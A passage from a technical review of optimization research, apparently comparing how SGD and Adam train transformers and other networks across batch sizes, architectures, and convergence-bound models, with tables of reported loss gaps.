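As batch size grows, Adam's perplexity barely changes, while SGD's more than doubles. But with a fixed number of tokens, larger batches also mean fewer steps, and SGD might just need more steps. To check, Srećković and colleagues trained models with 8 to 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, for 2,500 to 160,000 steps. The gap narrowed with longer training at every batch size, so SGD learns slowly with large batches but doesn't get stuck. With 16 sequences per batch and 160,000 steps, SGD finished ahead of Adam. It also beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using about 16,000 tokens per batch and 500,000 and 850,000 steps respectively.

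These wins probably overstate SGD's advantage. Gradient estimates are noisier with small batches, so Adam's denominator has to average over more steps, but the 1-billion-parameter run used β2 = 0.95. By the usual rule of thumb, a β2 of 0.95 at 524,000 tokens per batch corresponds to 0.998 at 16,000. When Zhang and colleagues tuned β1 and β2 separately on a 50-million-parameter model in their 2026 study, Adam roughly matched SGD at the smallest batch sizes. The best β2 was 0.999 with 16 sequences per batch and 0.9999 with one. They interpret this as Adam turning into SGD, since a denominator averaged over so many steps hardly changes. That is only partly right, because each parameter still has its own denominator.

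Srećković and colleagues also tested whether existing explanations account for SGD's success with small batches. The mix of frequent and rare tokens was about the same at 64 and 1,024 sequences per batch. With the large batch, SGD trailed Adam on every frequency group, and by the most on rare tokens, as the rare-word explanation predicts. With the small batch, the extra deficit on rare tokens disappeared. Directional sharpness, the curvature along the update, was high for SGD with large batches and close to Adam's with small ones. It therefore correlates with SGD's performance but doesn't explain why batch size matters.

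### Training on one sequence at a time

In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-million-parameter transformer on 600 million tokens with batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens. The smallest batch gives about 1.2 million steps and the largest fewer than 300. For each batch size, they searched the settings of SGD, Adam, Adafactor and Muon jointly, which took 3,110 runs. They used SGD without momentum, which stores nothing besides the weights. All four optimizers did best with the smallest batch and reached similar losses there. As the batch grew, the losses rose and the gaps between optimizers widened.

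Two larger tests support this less firmly:

- On a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512. SGD had the best of four learning rates, though, while AdamW ran with standard settings that nobody had tuned for this model.
- On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Marek and colleagues tuned the learning rate of every optimizer, and SGD finished slightly behind AdamW. Adam and Adafactor with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512.

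Marek and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers found that Adam does badly with small batches. They repeated one such experiment, in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256 with β2 fixed at 0.95. When they adjusted β2 so that the denominator averaged over the same number of tokens at every batch size, the small batches did as well as the large ones. Adam was also far less sensitive to its settings with one sequence per batch than with large batches.

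They hypothesize that SGD struggles with large batches because it handles long steps worse than Adam does. For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch allows fewer steps, so each has to be longer. A long step relies on the gradient staying accurate far from the point where the optimizer computed it. In a toy problem with one steep and one shallow direction, ten long steps overshot along the steep direction, and momentum helped by damping the oscillation. With a hundred short, noisy steps, momentum made little difference.

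SGD is still not a practical replacement for Adam in large runs. Batches of one or two sequences cut hardware utilization by roughly 30–70% in these experiments, and Marek and colleagues advise against them. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy, which on a large cluster can be many millions of tokens. At 16,000 tokens per batch, Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens would take about 950 million consecutive steps, or three years at ten steps per second.

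### Why SGD gains so little from larger batches

Sign descent makes more progress per step when the gradient is cleaner. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derived how much more. They approximated sign descent by a continuous process with random noise. For a parameter with gradient g, and normally distributed noise of size σ in the gradient of a single example, the average step with a batch of B examples is

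η erf(√(B/2) · g/σ)

Here erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. While the noise dominates, the average step is close to

0.8 η √B · g/σ

so quadrupling the batch doubles the progress per step until the sign is nearly always right. SGD's average step stays at ηg.

The formula also shows how the learning rate has to change when the number of tokens is fixed. A batch 16 times larger leaves a sixteenth of the steps. At the same η, sign descent makes four times as much progress per step, so η has to rise fourfold to cover the same distance. SGD needs η to rise sixteenfold. In the first experiment by Srećković and colleagues, Adam's best learning rate rose fivefold between the smallest and largest batches, from 0.001 to 0.005. SGD's best rate was 0.5 for both, and its best momentum fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Their printed momentum update omits the factor (1 − β).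 Including it makes SGD's rate of 0.5 equivalent to 25 with the smallest batch and 10 with the largest, so the rate fell when it needed to rise sixteenfold. A limit set by curvature would have this effect.

The square-root rule is only approximate for Adam. Marek and colleagues found that Adam's best learning rate rose by a factor of about 3 as the batch size grew from 1 to 1,024 sequences, whereas the rule predicts a factor of 32.

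To test the argument without a transformer, Srećković and colleagues used the quadratic losses from *Why Transformers Need Adam*, which have nine curvatures in three blocks. They added noise by computing each gradient from a random subset of the data. Larger batches helped Adam and sign descent but helped SGD little, whether the blocks had similar or unequal curvature. Adam's lead over SGD was largest with unequal blocks.

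The argument applies to early training. Near a minimum, noise keeps the loss from falling further, so larger batches help SGD too. On convex losses with constant noise, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues find that the remaining loss is proportional to σ² for SGD and roughly to σ for sign descent, so SGD gains more from less noise at that stage. Language models may never reach that stage. Marek and colleagues suspect that a single pass over the data ends far from convergence, where many noisy steps are better than a few clean ones. In the lecture slides *Training LLMs*, Orvieto (2026) concludes from convergence bounds that a batch size of 1 is already optimal for SGD.

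### One study of all the explanations

Each explanation for the gap comes with its own experiments, usually on one kind of data and with different tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested them together. They used four kinds of data and trained at least one transformer and one other network on each:

| Data | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | GPT, 50M parameters | the same network with gated convolutions instead of attention |
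| Photographs in about 19,000 classes (ImageNet-21K) | vision transformer, 18M | ResNet-50 |
| Human genome | GPT, 10M | network with a linear form of attention |
| Drug-like molecules | graph transformer, 0.27M | graph attention network, 0.27M |

For every batch size, they searched over learning rates and over momentum values from 0.9 to 0.999, with β1 = β2 for Adam. They clipped the gradient norm at 1 for both optimizers and compared final training losses. On text and images, the learning rates were mostly ten times apart, which could hide or create differences of a few percent.

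Attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for Adam to reach a lower loss than SGD. On text, with 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens per batch, SGD's final loss was about 8% above Adam's for the ordinary transformer and about 10% above it for the version with gated convolutions instead of attention. For the vision transformer, with 256 images per batch, SGD's final loss was about 12% below Adam's.

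**Rare words.** The genome data has a vocabulary of five symbols, the four DNA letters and a marker for unsequenced positions. The four letters are almost equally common, yet SGD's loss was about 11% higher than Adam's, a difference of 0.127. The percentage understates the gap. Adam's loss works out to about 1.15, and guessing evenly among the four letters gives a loss of 1.39, so SGD improved on guessing only about half as much as Adam did. The gap remained when the letters were grouped in fours or sixes, which produces hundreds or thousands of tokens with very unequal frequencies. On the molecules, where the model predicts a number rather than a class, SGD's error was about 20% higher than Adam's.

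In the image experiments, by contrast, rare classes didn't always produce a gap between SGD and Adam. Zhang and colleagues first reproduced Kunstner and colleagues' experiment with a vision transformer on imbalanced photographs, and SGD finished 0.183 behind Adam. With a more modern transformer and norm clipping, SGD finished only 0.012 behind and was ahead for most of the run. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, including the activation function and the first layer, so it is unclear which mattered. ImageNet-21K also has unequal class frequencies, and SGD did better than Adam there.

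**Differences between layers.** Zhang and colleagues trained some layers of the text model with Adam and the rest with SGD:

| Layers trained with Adam | Final loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalization | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embeddings | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output | 3.780 | 69% |
| Normalization and output | 3.737 | 83% |
| Normalization, output and embeddings | 3.719 | 88% |
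| All | 3.683 | 100% |

The output layer matters most, as Zhao and colleagues had found. The mixed runs had separate learning rates and momentum values for the two groups of layers and a search of 225 runs each, so some of their improvement may come from extra tuning. Only the last 12% of the gap comes from the attention and feed-forward layers, which do most of a transformer's computation.

### From a ResNet to a ConvNeXt

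Changing the architecture can reverse the ranking of Adam and SGD even when the data stay the same. ConvNeXt is a convolutional image model that borrows design choices from vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and added three of these choices one after another, retuning both optimizers each time. They trained each network for one pass over ImageNet-21K with 1,024 images per batch.

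| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | SGD relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | 13% better |
| + layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | 7% better |
| + GeLU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | 0.5% worse |
| + convolutions that treat each channel separately | 6.071 | 6.791 | 12% worse |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | 16% worse |

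The three changes barely affected Adam's loss but raised SGD's by 1.45. The ranking reversed because the network became harder for SGD to train. Applied alone to ResNet-50, each change left SGD between 7% and 12% ahead. Because the changes reinforce each other, it is difficult to assign a fixed share of the gap to any one component.

### The crossover batch size

Zhang and colleagues varied the batch size while keeping the amount of data fixed. In every pair of network and dataset, Adam improved relative to SGD as the batch grew. The crossover batch size, above which Adam does better, depended on both the network and the dataset. Image models had the largest crossovers, whether transformers or convolutional networks, which fits SGD's good record on images. The shift towards Adam also appeared with weight decay, on validation data, and in larger models (a 250-million-parameter language model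 and a 128-million-parameter vision transformer).

In two cases, the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD lay outside the tested range. Adam was ahead on genome data even with a single sequence per batch. SGD still trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K better than Adam did at 65,536 images per batch.

The number of steps also matters. For the vision transformer, making more passes over the data at a fixed batch size shrank the gap between the optimizers towards zero, whichever was ahead after one pass.

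Zhang and colleagues tested whether Adam's advantage on text comes only from the start of training. They trained the 50-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens with Adam at a constant learning rate, saving it after 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the run. From each checkpoint, they continued with either Adam or SGD, both retuned and with falling learning rates. Adam reached a lower loss from every checkpoint, and SGD with a falling rate only about matched Adam at a constant rate. When they instead trained the model for 80 passes over 10 million tokens of simple stories, both optimizers brought the loss close to zero. The noise argument covers only early training, so it can explain Adam's advantage from every checkpoint only if a single pass over a large dataset stays in that phase throughout.

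### A model of the crossover

Zhang and colleagues model the crossover with convergence bounds from Kovalev's *Understanding Gradient Orthogonalization for Deep Learning via Non-Euclidean Trust-Region Optimization* (2025). The bounds cover a family of optimizers that take the steepest step of size at most η along a running average of the gradient. The family includes normalized SGD with momentum, Signum and Muon, which differ in how they measure the size of a step. Zhang and colleagues use normalized SGD as a stand-in for clipped SGD, and Signum for Adam.

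Suppose the optimizer sees T examples in batches of B. Let δ be the distance from the starting loss to the lowest possible one, σ the noise in a single example's gradient, d the number of parameters, and α = 1 − β the weight of the newest gradient. Leaving out fixed numerical factors, Kovalev's upper bound on the gradient's size is

δB/(ηT) + ρσ√B/(αT) + √α ρσ/√B + Lη + Lη/α

For normalized SGD, L is L2 and ρ is 1. For Signum, L is L∞ and ρ is √d. Zhang and colleagues then insert the values of η and α that are best for long training, which leaves three terms:

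(Lδ)^¼ √(ρσ) / T^¼ + (ρσ)² / √(LδTB) + (Lδ)^¾ B / (√(ρσ) T^¾)

The first two terms are always larger for Signum. The last one grows with the batch, and it is smaller for Signum only if

r = L∞ / L2 < d^⅓

If r is above d^⅓, all three terms favour normalized SGD, so its bound is smaller at every batch size. If r is below d^⅓, Signum's bound can become the smaller one as the batch grows, or it may already be smaller at a batch size of 1, depending on the noise and the other constants. In the earlier example of 1,000 parabolas with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is 7.5 and d^⅓ is 10, so a crossover is possible. If all the curvatures were equal, r would be 1,000 and normalized SGD would have the smaller bound at every batch size. If the kth largest curvature in a large model is proportional to 1/kᵖ, a crossover is possible when p is above 2/3.

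Zhang and colleagues match their results to these cases:

- Most of their settings, which show a crossover, fit an r below d^⅓.
- The genome model fits an r below d^⅓ with Signum ahead from the start.
- ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K fits an r above d^⅓.

They did not measure r for any of these networks, so they assigned the cases after seeing which optimizer won. The model allows every outcome they observed, so its agreement with their results is weak evidence for it. Xie and colleagues' rough estimates for GPT-2 would put r at more than half the number of parameters, far above d^⅓, in which case SGD should always win. But those estimates come from two different training runs, and the method can greatly overstate L∞, so they don't settle the matter.

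An upper bound can be far above what an optimizer achieves in practice, so comparing the bounds for normalized SGD and Signum may not show which performs better. The two bounds also limit different quantities, the gradient's Euclidean length for normalized SGD and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for Signum.

The crossover comes from using the formula for α outside its range. In the five-term bound, no term decreases as L or ρ increases, and Signum has the larger value of both. Signum's bound is therefore at least as high as normalized SGD's for any η and α, and so also when both methods are fully tuned. The simplified formula assumes that α is small. With 1,000 parameters, r = 7.5 and the constants that Zhang and colleagues use for illustration (T = 1,000,000, δ = 10, σ = 0.1 and L2 = 1), the two curves cross at a batch size of about 1,350. There the formula sets normalized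 SGD's α to about 43, but α can't exceed 1. The shift towards Adam in the experiments is therefore much better established than this explanation of it.

### Why reported gaps run from 8% to over 50%

The table compares language-model experiments using percentages relative to Adam's loss. It shows Orvieto and Gower's results with and without norm clipping.

| Comparison | Parameters | Tokens per batch | Steps | SGD clipped? | Gap in loss | Gap in percent |
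|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srećković and colleagues | 160M | 33,000 | 40,000 | yes | 0.07 | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50M | 262,000 | 3,800 | yes | 0.31 | 8% |
| Orvieto and Gower | 160M | 524,000 | 6,200 | yes | 0.55 | 18% |
| Srećković and colleagues | 160M | 524,000 | 2,500 | yes | 0.81 | 24% |
| Orvieto and Gower | 160M | 524,000 | 6,200 | no | 0.90 | 29% |
| Glentis and colleagues | 130M | 524,000 | 5,000 | no | 1.96 | 63% |
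| Glentis and colleagues | 7B | 1 million | 95,000 | no | 1.27 | 57% |

Batch size accounts for much of the range in the gap. In Srećković and colleagues' experiments, changing the batch size moved the gap from 2% to 24% while little else changed. Orvieto and Gower found a gap of 18% with models and batches of about the same size, and their run being 2.5 times longer probably explains part of the difference from 24%.

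In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, clipping reduced the gap from 0.90 to 0.55. Clipping also permits higher learning rates, as does more momentum in some conventions, so their effects are hard to separate across papers. Glentis and colleagues ran plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.5. The best clipped SGD run of Srećković and colleagues, with the same number of tokens per batch, used a rate equivalent to 10. This twentyfold difference probably accounts for a large part of the 63% gap.

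Model size has no clear effect of its own. Glentis and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. From smallest to largest, plain SGD's loss was 63%, 49%, 57% and 57% above Adam's. The gap was largest on the smallest model, even though the two larger models had twice as many tokens per batch, which should have widened their gaps.

Stopping a learning-rate grid too early can produce what looks like an effect of scale. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, where the gap reached 46%, SGD trained networks of width 1,024 worse than networks of width 256 at every learning rate up to 100. On the model that the researchers tested above 100, the wider network reached the lower loss (5.00 against 5.07).
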